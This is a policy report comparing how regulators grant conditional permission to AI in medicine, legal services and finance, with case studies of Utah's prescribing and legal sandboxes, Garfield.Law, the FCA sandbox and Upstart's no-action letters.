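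The EU has delayed most of the relevant dates. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, instead of 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, a sandbox could help medical companies prepare, but its protection from fines is worth relatively little to most of them because the obligations they would be most likely to breach are not yet in force.

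The European Union made these changes in a 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It also extends the AI Act's rules on real-world testing outside sandboxes to AI in regulated products. Other laws on such testing still apply, so companies must still follow the rules on clinical studies of medical devices. The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox for some systems built on general-purpose models, such as large language models.

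Progress has been slow. Marcelin (2026) reported in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that in August 2025 Spain had the only working AI sandbox among the 27 member states. It hosted 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write compliance guidelines. Marcelin also warned that companies may choose the country with the least strict sandbox. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes, which Divissenko (2026) describes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* as non-binding. It may help countries coordinate, but it could not compel a lenient authority to become stricter.

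### Other US states and the federal SANDBOX Act

Texas has the law most like Utah's. Its sandbox gives companies legal protection and limited access to the market while they test AI without the licences they would otherwise need, according to Manatt's *Testing the Future of AI*. Health care is eligible. The state's Department of Information Resources and any other relevant agency must approve each application. The company must assess the benefits and the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, plan how to reduce risks, and prove that it complies with federal AI laws. A test may last up to 36 months, the same maximum as a Utah agreement with both extensions.

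Legion Health already ran its online clinic in Texas but chose Utah for its AI renewals. This suggests that a sandbox law alone may not be enough to attract a clinical pilot. Utah also had an office that approached companies and a licensing regulator willing to sign an agreement. Still, one company's choice shows little about the Texas sandbox, which opened only in January 2026.

Delaware's legislature asked for a draft law on a sandbox for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and a subcommittee of the state's AI commission was still refining the draft in January 2026. Arizona opened the first state sandbox in the United States in 2018, for financial products. Manatt notes that financial sandboxes are not open to health care companies. AI sandbox bills in Oklahoma and Pennsylvania did not pass in 2025, nor did an Ohio sandbox bill that was not specific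 to AI.

Utah appears to be the only state that has used a sandbox to let AI make clinical decisions. Manatt suggests that states with similar programmes could recognise one another's approvals, so that companies would not have to repeat the same application. Mutual recognition would also extend the effects of one state's mistake to patients in other states. If Texas had automatically accepted Doctronic's original formulary, its patients could have renewed flecainide through the AI until someone in Utah objected.

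US Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies ask for waivers from federal regulations, including the FDA's approval requirements. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten. A waiver could settle whether a prescribing AI needs the FDA's permission. It is less clear whether a waiver could lift the requirement for a licensed prescriber, because Congress itself wrote that rule. The bill did not progress in 2025.

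In December 2025, the FDA announced a narrower exemption, a pilot called TEMPO, linked to a federal programme that pays for technology in chronic care. Up to 40 US manufacturers may offer patients in that programme devices that the FDA has not yet authorised. TEMPO resembles the London sandbox more than Utah's because it relaxes the rules for a product without giving the product a clinician's authority.

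### Autonomy through product approval

A company can also get permission for AI to make clinical decisions on its own without joining a sandbox. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

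Abràmoff and colleagues tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and published the results in 2018. Of the 819 people whose results they could analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected it in 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of about 90%. The researchers had set minimum targets for both figures before the trial. About one in 23 of the people the software cleared had the disease, 25 in all. Annual screening limits the harm, since most of them would be screened again a year later.

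This evidence is better than agreement with a company's own physicians because the trial measured how often the software was right about the disease. An independent reading centre decided who had retinopathy, using more detailed images than the software received. The FDA limited the device to adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy and required clinics to use a specified camera. The device is not for pregnant patients, whose retinopathy can worsen quickly.

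A trial of prescription renewals would be harder to design, because a good enough photograph shows retinopathy but no image shows whether someone should stay on sertraline. The eye trial established how many cases the software misses, though not whether people screened by it keep their sight for longer. Nobody yet knows the equivalent miss rate for Doctronic's AI.

England's health service instead uses DERM, software made by Skin Analytics, on the condition that more evidence is collected. A health worker photographs a suspicious patch of skin through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and the software sorts it by likely diagnosis. DERM has European approval, in the highest risk class for devices, to rule out cancer without a dermatologist. In 2025, NICE recommended it for three years for patients whom a doctor has already referred with suspected skin cancer. During that time, the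 health service and the company are to collect more evidence, including on its accuracy on black and brown skin and how it compares with dermatologists who assess photographs remotely. NICE will then decide whether to recommend routine use.

Skin Analytics reports that DERM is right 99.8% of the time when it rules out melanoma, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. At those rates, 1 in every 500 people DERM clears would have melanoma, compared with 5 or 6 in every 500 cleared by dermatologists. But this measure depends heavily on what share of patients have melanoma. If 3% had it, a program that called every mole harmless would be right 97% of the time. The comparison is therefore fair only if DERM and the dermatologists saw similar patients.

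NICE's condition differs from Utah's because another body had already checked that DERM was safe enough to sell and approved it as a device. The health service is still finding out whether DERM is worth using and for whom. In Utah, patients use the product while the state gathers evidence on its safety.

| Route | What is relaxed | Who decides | Are real patients affected? | Evidence required | What follows success |
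|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's prescribing agreements | State licensing and telehealth rules | The Office and the Division | Yes | A plan for managing risks, then agreement with physicians | Less physician review while the agreement lasts |
| AI Airlock | Nothing | MHRA | No | Results from an agreed test plan | Lessons for future guidance; the product still needs approval |
| London sandbox | Essential device requirements and safety marking | MHRA, then each health service provider | Yes | Clinical evidence, then monthly reports | Full certification and possibly wider use |
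| EU AI Act sandboxes | Fines for breaching the AI Act | The national authority | Only if the plan includes real-world testing | Results from an agreed plan | An exit report that can support approval |
| Texas sandbox | State licences and other authorisations | The Department of Information Resources and any agency concerned | They could be | Assessment of benefits, a plan to reduce risks and proof of federal compliance | The company must meet the ordinary rules once the test ends |
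| LumineticsCore eye screening | Nothing | FDA | Yes | A trial against an independent reading centre | Sale across the United States for the approved use |
| DERM skin cancer triage | NICE's usual demand for fuller evidence before it recommends a product | NICE, after device approval | Yes | Early evidence of accuracy, then three years of further data | A decision on routine use |

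## Conditional permission for AI in legal services

In most US states, a company whose software tells people how the law applies to their problem risks prosecution for practising law without a licence. Utah began relaxing that rule in August 2020, when its Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened a sandbox for legal services. The court wanted to help people who never reach a lawyer, and in its founding order it cited an estimate that 82% of the legal needs of lower-income Utahns went unmet (reproduced in Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, 2025).

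The Utah Supreme Court can authorise a provider to practise law for a limited time. Its *Sandbox Authorization Packet* (2020) contains such an order for 1Law, a company whose services rely partly on software. The order goes further than Doctronic's agreement, in which the Division mainly promises not to enforce the law on unlicensed practice.

### How the court sorts providers by risk

Companies may apply if people who are not lawyers own part of them, share fees with their lawyers or deliver the legal service, or if software delivers it. Ordinary law firms stay outside. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that designed the model for the sandbox, describes three levels:

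- At the low level, licensed lawyers or paralegals do the legal work, but others own or invest in the business. The provider sends the regulator data every three months.
- At the moderate level, software or people without a licence deliver the service. A Utah lawyer oversees its design and keeps checking its quality. The provider reports monthly, and the court may order an audit.
- At the high level, no lawyer is regularly involved. Two independent lawyers must assess the service before it opens. The provider reports monthly and must undergo an audit once it has closed 20 to 30 cases.

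The court originally called these "levels of risk" but now calls them "levels of innovation." For an audit, the provider pays $2,000, gathers 20 files and removes the clients' names. Two lawyers with experience in the field then review the files separately.

Supervision then eases, as it does in Doctronic's phases. After 12 months of satisfactory progress and 50, 100 or 150 completed services, depending on its level, a provider can get an annual licence and report only twice a year. It must pass a compliance review and, at the high level, a quality audit, in which auditors judge the work itself rather than measure an agreement rate.

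The court recognises three harms. A client may get an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result, fail to use a legal right through ignorance or bad advice, or buy an unnecessary or inappropriate service. Under the founding order, the regulator sets a tolerable level for each harm and generally acts only when evidence shows that the harm exceeds that level. It must also compare the risk with what clients could realistically get otherwise, which is often no lawyer. The Office makes a similar argument when it compares Doctronic's AI with busy clinics.

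### Fourteen complaints about 76,216 services

*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024, providers had delivered 76,216 services and the regulator had received 14 complaints, nine of them about one of the three harms. That is one complaint for every 5,444 services and one harm complaint for every 8,468.

The published figures are not entirely reliable. Cornett and colleagues repeat the regulator's rate of one complaint per 4,011 services, which would mean 19 complaints, not 14. They also put the rate below 0.01%, although 14 complaints come to nearly 0.02%. The court had already reported 14 complaints in March 2023, when providers had delivered just over 40,000 services. Either nobody complained about the next 36,000 or so, or the count missed some complaints.

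Even an accurate count would show little about AI. About four-fifths of the services came from lawyers, their employees, or form-filling software with a lawyer involved. The rest came from people without a law licence or from other software, also with a lawyer involved.

A larger problem is that clients often cannot tell that they received bad advice. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Sandbox Complaint Form* is for people who believe they have suffered one of the three harms, including a failure to use their rights "through ignorance", but people who still do not know about a right cannot report failing to use it. End-of-life planning was the most common service in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a badly drafted will may cause no problems until after the client dies.

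The complaint rate is therefore compatible with very different levels of harm. If one service in 1,000 had gone seriously wrong, about 76 clients would have been harmed, and roughly one in eight of them would have complained. If one in 100 had gone seriously wrong, 762 clients would have been harmed, and only one in 85 would have complained. There is also no good benchmark, because nobody systematically collects the same data on ordinary lawyers.

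Audits are better evidence than complaints because a lawyer can recognise an error that the client missed. In the three audits the regulator completed by January 2024, the auditors found no material or substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. But if each audit covered 20 files, the auditors examined only 60. By the rule of three, finding no harm in 60 files is consistent with harm in up to 5% of cases, about 400 times the rate of harm complaints. The providers also gathered the files themselves, so the sample may not have been typical.

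The court has tried to improve its evidence. In 2023 it required providers to ask every client how likely they were to recommend the service and how they had benefited. This should bring in more complaints, but a client with an invalid will may recommend the service without knowing of the problem. The founding order also allows anonymous testing by "secret shoppers", so a lawyer posing as a client could find errors that complaints and surveys would not reveal.

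### Why the court began removing its safest providers

By February 2023 the sandbox had received 105 applications and the court had authorised 49 providers. It then stopped taking applications while it tightened the rules. New applicants had to show they would reach people the market served poorly. Owners and major investors had to pass background checks and accept some of a lawyer's duties to clients, such as loyalty and confidentiality.

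In September 2024 the court went further and required providers to have a substantial effect on clients in Utah. It also told its advisory committee to identify existing providers that did not qualify. Three-quarters of the providers in the sandbox were low-level ones whose only novelty was their ownership, and the court expected most of them to leave. They were using up staff time, and some had no meaningful presence in Utah. The court therefore tightened the sandbox largely by removing the providers it considered least risky, because it could learn the least from them.

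Some providers had also used their authorisation to suggest that the court endorsed them. The court withdrew the official badge they displayed on their websites and required them to invite complaints and feedback instead. The limit on advertising in Doctronic's contract guards against the same problem.

The court resumed audits and called them the most valuable source of information on harm. It also stopped admitting companies that mainly sell immigration services for profit, because it saw a high risk to clients and little prospect of useful innovation. Immigration had recently been the second most common type of service.

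The sandbox now operates within the Utah State Bar and is authorised until August 2027, according to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office* page. The founding order promised that safe providers could eventually leave with an ordinary licence, but in February 2025 they still had no way to do so. Providers told Cornett and colleagues that this uncertainty made them hesitate to take part. Doctronic faces the same uncertainty.

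### AI arrived outside the sandbox

In Utah's legal sandbox, the court authorised only one service to operate without a lawyer, and it withdrew before launch. Only three moderate-level providers used software: 1Law, the contract-review company Superlegal, and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records and has since left.

In an August draft report, the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform (2026) concludes that the sandbox "was ahead of its time". When the sandbox opened, legal software mostly assembled documents. By the time AI could handle complex legal tasks, people were using general chatbots directly and companies saw little reason to apply. SixFifty, an early applicant, works outside the sandbox and tells users that its product does not give legal advice.

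A chatbot can draft a court filing for a user to submit, but it cannot supply a prescription drug such as apixaban unless a pharmacy accepts the prescription. Doctronic therefore needed the state's cooperation in a way that most legal AI companies do not.

The committee's working group on AI now recommends exempting legal software from the rules on unauthorised practice if it carries specified disclaimers. The court had appeared open to this approach, according to the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March. Texas has created an exemption by statute. Colorado has instead promised not to prosecute, for three years, platforms that meet published criteria, such as quality checks, privacy disclosures and a clear statement that the provider is not a lawyer. This resembles the Division's promise to Doctronic but applies to any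 platform that meets the criteria.

Such policies let AI give legal advice more freely than a sandbox would, but they produce less information about harm. They could also make it harder for an injured user to sue. A statement that the service is not legal advice could help the company argue that it never owed the user a lawyer's duty of care, although a warning that AI makes mistakes does not by itself excuse the company from liability for those mistakes. The court could require disclaimers of legal advice and still prohibit disclaimers of liability, as the Office did with Nolla Health.

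### Garfield's conditions in England

In England and Wales, by contrast, anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation for others. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts, and described it as the first purely AI-based firm it had approved. Approval took eight months, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

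The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* describes how Garfield's AI checks that a claim is legally sufficient and not too old, writes the letters required before a lawsuit, and drafts and submits the claim. The AI can also reply to a defence and prepare the papers for trial. Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* reports that the firm says it does not advise on the merits of a case. But the difference between checking a claim and advising on it is small, because a business told that its claim is legally sufficient may well take this as advice to sue.

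The SRA announced these conditions and safeguards:

- Garfield handles debts through the small claims court. The announcement gives no separate value limit, but that court normally hears money claims of up to £10,000.
- The AI cannot propose case law, because language models sometimes invent cases.
- The AI takes a step only after the client approves it.
- Named solicitors answer for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong.
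- Staff supervise claims more closely during the launch phase. The announcement does not require them to check every output, and it gives no number of claims or error rate at which they may check less.
- The firm must carry at least the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every law firm.

Like a formulary, the ban on case law removes one kind of error outright. It does little harm in small debt claims, because most depend on whether the seller delivered the goods and the buyer paid. Client approval is a useful check on those facts but a weak one on the law, because a builder chasing an invoice may not notice that the AI has cited the wrong rule on interest.

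### What has happened since

Garfield won a case in court in June 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026). *AI Law Firm Scores UK Courtroom First* (Borman, 2026) reported that the win was "being billed" as the first by an AI lawyer. One win shows that the process can work from start to finish, but it would be more useful to know how many claims Garfield has handled and how often its solicitors correct the AI.

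Other firms have followed. Conclusive Legal, which offers fixed-price litigation and describes itself as "human first", opened with SRA approval in November 2026, according to *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (Legal Futures, 2026). The same month, Lawfairy, a technology-only law firm, completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national who obtained a UK visa (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). Utah's court, by contrast, closed the field of immigration to new for-profit providers.

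The SRA warned law firms about AI in August 2026. *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’* (Cox, 2026) reports that some specialists thought the warning overdue. But many legal AI companies are outside the SRA's regulation. *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI* (Rose, 2026) reports that three of the four businesses the British government praised for using AI to widen access to justice were unregulated. A company can therefore avoid conditions like Garfield's by advising clients and leaving them to file their own claims.

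### Legal and clinical conditions compared

| Condition | Utah's legal sandbox | Garfield | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | The services named in the authorisation | Small debt claims, without case law | Renewals of listed drugs |
| Customer's approval | No general rule for each step | Needed for every step | The patient requests the renewal and can ask for a human |
| Early human checks | At the high level, two lawyers before launch and an audit after 20 to 30 cases | Closer supervision, with no published number | A physician checks every renewal before it goes out |
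| Later human checks | A lawyer's regular quality reviews at the moderate level | Continuing supervision, with no published sampling rate | Review after issue, falling to 5% to 10% of renewals |
| Professional responsibility | Licensed lawyers, where they are involved | Named solicitors, for every output | The named physician has protection if they do nothing else |
| Insurance | The court may require it | Required | Not required by the contract |

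Doctronic's agreement is the most precise about how many cases a human must check. Garfield's published conditions are much less precise about this, but much clearer about who is responsible.

Errors by the two systems also harm different people. The patient suffers if Doctronic's AI wrongly renews a drug, but if Garfield's AI pursues a debt that somebody has already paid, the main victim may be the supposed debtor, who never chose Garfield or approved any of its steps. The supposed debtor can contest the claim but may lose by default if they ignore the letters.

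Litigation exposes many errors quickly, because the other side has every reason to point out a mistake and a judge may examine the claim. A pharmacist may question a prescription, but nobody has a similar incentive to challenge it. However, if Garfield's AI wrongly tells a business that its claim is too old, the business may give up and never learn of the error, just as a patient can stay on too low a dose of a blood-pressure drug without knowing it.

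Most of Garfield's mistakes should be easier to put right than a clinical AI's. A court can set aside a default judgment, and an insurer can repay a lost debt of a few thousand pounds. Money can compensate a patient for a bleed in the brain but cannot undo it. But bad immigration advice can separate a family, and a missed deadline can end a valid claim for good. How much checking a task needs therefore depends more on the harm a mistake could do than on whether the task belongs to law or medicine.

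The two arrangements differ most in how they treat the responsible professional. Garfield's solicitors answer for outputs they never read, so they have a strong reason to keep checking even if the SRA stops asking them to. The Law360 report *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns* describes the same principle for solicitors who use AI generally. Doctronic's named physicians, by contrast, are protected from discipline only if they stay out of the case. Utah could copy the English rule by making a named physician answer for the AI's renewals. Doctronic would probably have to pay that physician more, and the physician would probably insist on reviewing more of the cases.

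## Conditional permission for AI in finance

Regulatory sandboxes began in finance. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the first one to applicants in June 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. In a close parallel to Doctronic's agreement, a US regulator held back from enforcing discrimination law against Upstart, a company whose AI helps decide who gets a loan, from 2017 to 2022, on condition that Upstart kept testing the AI.

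### The British sandbox

A firm needs the FCA's authorisation to offer most financial services in Britain. In the sandbox, the FCA usually grants a restricted authorisation, under which the firm meets requirements in proportion to its test and may do only the volume of business set out in its testing plan. The FCA originally ran two six-month test periods a year. The FCA can also waive a rule, give individual guidance, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. Such a letter is the closest of these to the Division's promise to Doctronic.

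Each firm must submit a final report before it leaves the sandbox. Most of the first firms with a restricted authorisation later obtained a full one, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). There is no equivalent full licence for Doctronic to obtain.

Every firm also needs an exit plan, so that it can close the test at any point with little harm to customers. One firm used its plan when too few customers signed up. The FCA designs other safeguards around the particular risk:

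- One firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made it hold extra capital to cover those loans.
- Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.
- Firms offering robo-advice, which is financial advice from software, usually had to have a qualified adviser check the results.

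In one robo-advice test, customers received the software's recommendation immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that an adviser had approved it. This is weaker than pre-issuance review because a customer could ignore the warning.

### Do sandboxes work?

In its first two rounds, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, of which 41 had led to a test by October 2017. *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (FCA, 2026) gives 55 acceptances for the same rounds. Three-quarters of the first group completed their tests. About 90% of those firms continued towards a wider launch, and at least 40% attracted investment during or after the test.

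The FCA also counted it as a success that every test followed the standard safeguards, but did not report how many customers complained or lost money. It described one savings product whose users saved significantly more than a control group of similar customers.

Hellmann and his colleagues at Oxford tried to separate two reasons why sandbox companies might do well. The FCA may pick stronger companies, or the sandbox may make companies stronger. The researchers took start-ups that entered between 2016 and 2019 and matched each with a high-growth start-up in the same industry, founded in the same year, that never entered. They then estimated an equation of this form:

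Outcome = α + β × (ever admitted) + γ × (after entry) + controls

The outcome is a measure of the company's size or fundraising. β captures how companies that ever entered the sandbox differ from those that never did, and γ captures how entrants changed after entering. The controls include the company's age, its industry and whether its headquarters are in London.

Sandbox companies averaged 22 employees and raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 11 employees and 12.8% of quarters for the matched companies. But Hellmann and colleagues found no significant improvement after entry, so the FCA seems mainly to have selected companies that were already stronger.

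The comparison of company size used only 46 matched pairs, too few to rule out a real benefit. The estimate implies that the number of employees grew by about 16% after entry, but the 95% range runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of nearly 80%.

They also report that a competing study, by Cornelli and colleagues (2022), found that companies raised about 15% more after entering the sandbox. The two teams treated companies' characteristics differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* cites the same 15% from an unnamed "independent study" and attributes it to an advantage that Britain "deliberately created". This claim goes too far, since stronger companies might have raised the extra money anyway.

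Hellmann and colleagues' most favourable finding is that when a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Companies outside the sandbox may have learned from the one inside what the FCA would accept. But the same pattern could also appear if the industry was already about to grow.

These studies measure funding and growth, which are weak evidence of whether customers were harmed. A company can attract investors while its customers lose money. Legion Health raised $17 million before its AI had renewed any prescriptions in Utah.

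### Live tests of AI

The Supercharged Sandbox, one of the FCA's two programmes specifically for AI, is for firms that are still experimenting. It gives them data, AI software and computing power from the chip company Nvidia. It received 132 applications and supported 23 firms, according to the FCA's *Theme 4* page on its digital work.

The FCA's AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. The first group joined in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows, and the smaller firms Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA selects more firms for AI live testing*. In April 2026 the FCA chose eight firms for the second group. Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists them as Barclays, Experian, UBS, GoCardless, Aereve, Coadjute, Palindrome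 and, for a second time, Scottish Widows.

Jones (2026) reported in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* that the second group of firms is testing AI that supports customers' investment choices, explains credit scores, detects money laundering and checks customers' identities. Advai, a London AI-testing company, helps the firms assess their risk controls and plan how to monitor the AI in use.

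Many of these firms have held full authorisation for years, so the FCA is mainly helping them control a new tool. Utah's pilots address the more basic question of whether the AI may do the work at all.

There are no published findings yet on how well the AI performed. The second group's tests should finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to Neopay's *FCA announces second cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026). The FCA's *Innovation Insights* describes AI tests in the ordinary sandbox too, of an app that gives fully automated savings and investment advice and of AI that helps assess small businesses for credit. AI featured in 31% of the 194 applications that the sandbox and its advisory counterpart received in 2025. The sandbox accepted only 13% of its applicants.

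### Upstart's no-action letters

Upstart supplies banks with a model that helps them decide whether to approve a personal loan and what interest rate to charge. Besides the applicant's credit history, the model uses information such as education and employment. By 2020 it had more than 800 variables.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and a lender can break the law without intending to. If a model puts one group at a disadvantage, the lender needs a legitimate business reason for using it, and must switch to a less discriminatory model if one would serve the same purpose. This rule, known as disparate impact, matters for Upstart because variables such as the college someone attended can correlate with race. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) complained that regulators had never specified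 which test results would show that an AI model broke the law.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, responded to this uncertainty with its first no-action letter. In the letter, the CFPB (2017) told Upstart that its staff had "no present intention" to recommend action against the company under the act. The letter lasted three years and covered only the model described in Upstart's request and in a confidential compliance plan. Staff could withdraw the letter at any time and for any reason. If Upstart broke its commitments, they could also take action over what it had done while the letter was in force.

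This was weaker than the Division's promise to Doctronic, because the CFPB expressly refused to be bound by the letter or to call it a waiver or a safe harbour. The second letter, of November 2020, gave firmer protection. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the CFPB would not bring an action over discrimination or use its powers against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices for another three years.

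### What Upstart had to test

Upstart had to compare its model with a hypothetical traditional model that used ordinary credit data and no machine learning. It reported to the CFPB every quarter. Upstart tested whether the AI approved more people at lower interest rates, and whether it produced larger gaps between groups than the traditional model did. If the gaps were larger, Upstart also had to check whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate.

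In the first published results, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual percentage rate (APR), a measure of a loan's yearly cost, was 16% lower (for example, about 18.5% instead of 22%). Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, according to the CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart found no gaps that required further analysis under its compliance plan.

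The company's 2020 application included figures for two years. "Near-prime" borrowers have credit scores from 620 to 660, slightly below what many lenders prefer.

| Applicants | Extra approvals, 2018 | Reduction in APR, 2018 | Extra approvals, 2019 | Reduction in APR, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 3.57 percentage points | 44% | 4.79 percentage points |
| Near-prime | 95% | 5.42 percentage points | 105% | 6.93 percentage points |

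Upstart ran these simulations itself, and the CFPB did not repeat them. The company also built the traditional model used for comparison, and a weaker model would have made the AI look better. More approvals help only if the new borrowers can repay. Upstart wrote that defaults had recently been at or below its predictions, but this was also the company's own figure.

Even so, the CFPB required evidence on whether customers did better with the AI than without it, which is a better question than Utah has asked of Doctronic.

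The 2020 letter also required Upstart to test how accurately the model predicted risk for each group, and to research less discriminatory versions that would still meet its business needs, according to FindKnowDo's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter to Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model*. Upstart had to notify the CFPB before making any significant change to the model.

### Why the arrangement ended early

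On 13 April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB wanted time to evaluate them. On 27 May, Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term from 36 months to 18, which would end it three days later. The CFPB treated this as a request for termination and ended the letter on 8 June.

Upstart explained that it needed to keep its risk models up to date while the economy was changing quickly, Banking Dive reported. This is a serious reason, because a model trained in good times may approve people who can no longer repay. But the CFPB also had good reason to slow down, because the public could mistake the letter for a finding that the model was lawful, and the CFPB had never done the analysis needed to determine that.

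The letter may also have become less valuable to Upstart, giving the company less reason to wait for a review. Three days before Upstart's request, the CFPB had replaced its innovation office and called its no-action letters and sandbox ineffective.

The published accounts of the 2020 letter mention a duty to give notice but no deadline for the CFPB's review. A fixed review period, with a faster route for urgent changes, might have kept the arrangement going. Clinical pilots face the same problem whenever a company updates its AI.

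Upstart could leave because it had never needed the letter to operate. It launched its loans in 2014, three years before the first letter. After the termination it could still supply its model to lenders, and Upstart (2022) promised to keep testing every update for fairness, though the letter no longer required it to. Doctronic needs its agreement before its AI can renew prescriptions alone, so Utah has much more power to insist on a review than the CFPB had.

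The Upstart case also shows how large an exempted product can become. In 2021, Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. The published 2017 letter set no limit on the number of borrowers, whereas the FCA would have written one into a restricted authorisation.

### What an outside monitor found

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data led to higher charges for graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, the two organisations and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax test Upstart's model independently.

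Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) found no evidence that individual variables were acting as close substitutes for race, sex or age. However, the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. Relman Colfax looked for a less discriminatory model whenever a group's approval rate was below 90% of the comparison group's. It found one that would probably have been workable, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete.

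Upstart's own tests had found no gaps that needed further analysis, but both results may be right. Upstart compared its AI with traditional lending, while Relman Colfax compared one group of applicants with another, using a later version of the model. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and the AI approves 60% and 50%. The AI raises the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 80% to 83%, but that is still below 90%. The Office and the Medical Board likewise judge Doctronic's AI against different standards.

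Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations of the monitor, Relman Colfax, but the two never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. Suppose the existing model scores 80 for accuracy, with a margin of error from 78 to 82, and a fairer one scores 79. Relman Colfax would accept the fairer model because its score is within the margin. Upstart would test both models on the same loans and reject the fairer one if it was reliably less accurate, even by one point.

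Upstart's method is better at detecting a small difference, but it does not show that the difference matters to anyone. Relman Colfax warned that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if it must match the existing one's accuracy exactly, although it conceded that a court might side with Upstart. No regulator had said how much accuracy a lender should give up for fairness, and years of careful testing could not settle this because it is a legal and moral question.

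### Why financial harm is easier to manage

When a borrower misses a payment, the lender sees it in its records within weeks. The lender or its investors lose money, so they want to find the mistake. They usually cannot lose more than the loan. Doctronic, by contrast, is paid before any harm to a patient appears and may never hear of it.

Errors in finance can also be hard to detect or repair. A lender never learns whether someone it rejected would have repaid. Discrimination is hard to see in an individual case because a rejected applicant does not know how the model treated everyone else. A refund cannot always repair the damage, since a debt that someone should never have been offered can lead to bankruptcy. But most financial losses can be measured in money, and a firm can set that sum aside in advance.

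### Which tools would work in medicine?

**Customer caps.** If 500 customers may each send up to £1,000 through a new payment service, no more than £500,000 is at risk at any one time. A cap on patients limits how many people the AI can harm, but not how badly. One of 500 patients taking a blood thinner could still bleed to death. Clinical agreements therefore need a formulary, which limits the drugs the AI may prescribe, as well as a cap on patients.

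Doctronic's phases determine how closely physicians check the AI but don't limit how many people may use it. A cap on patients could hold the pilot at 1,000 until the state knew what had happened to them. With 90-day supplies, the state would have to wait at least three months, because harm from the last renewals would take time to appear.

Utah could require Doctronic to carry insurance or keep a reserve, as the FCA required of the firm that guaranteed house sales. The reserve could pay an injured patient's medical bills without proof of negligence. The United States has a similar fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose.

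Deciding whom to pay would be harder in medicine than in payments. A missing bank transfer is obvious, but a patient on heart drugs may have a heart attack even if the AI made no mistake. A payments regulator can also reasonably accept more failures in exchange for a guaranteed refund, because a full refund comes close to undoing a failed transfer. Accepting more strokes in exchange for guaranteed compensation would not make sense, because money can't undo a stroke.

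Utah could require Doctronic to compare its AI's renewals with ordinary renewals, which its pilot does not do, and to report results by age, sex and race, as Upstart did. These tests would cost more than Upstart's. A lender can quickly run last year's applications through a new model because the model needs only the data on file. Doctronic's AI gathers its data by asking questions, and if a new version asks better ones, the old conversations will not contain the answers.

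Loan outcomes are also easier to judge than medical ones. Repayment largely shows that the lender was right to approve the loan, but a patient who feels well may still be on the wrong dose, so outcome tests in medicine need clinical measurements too.

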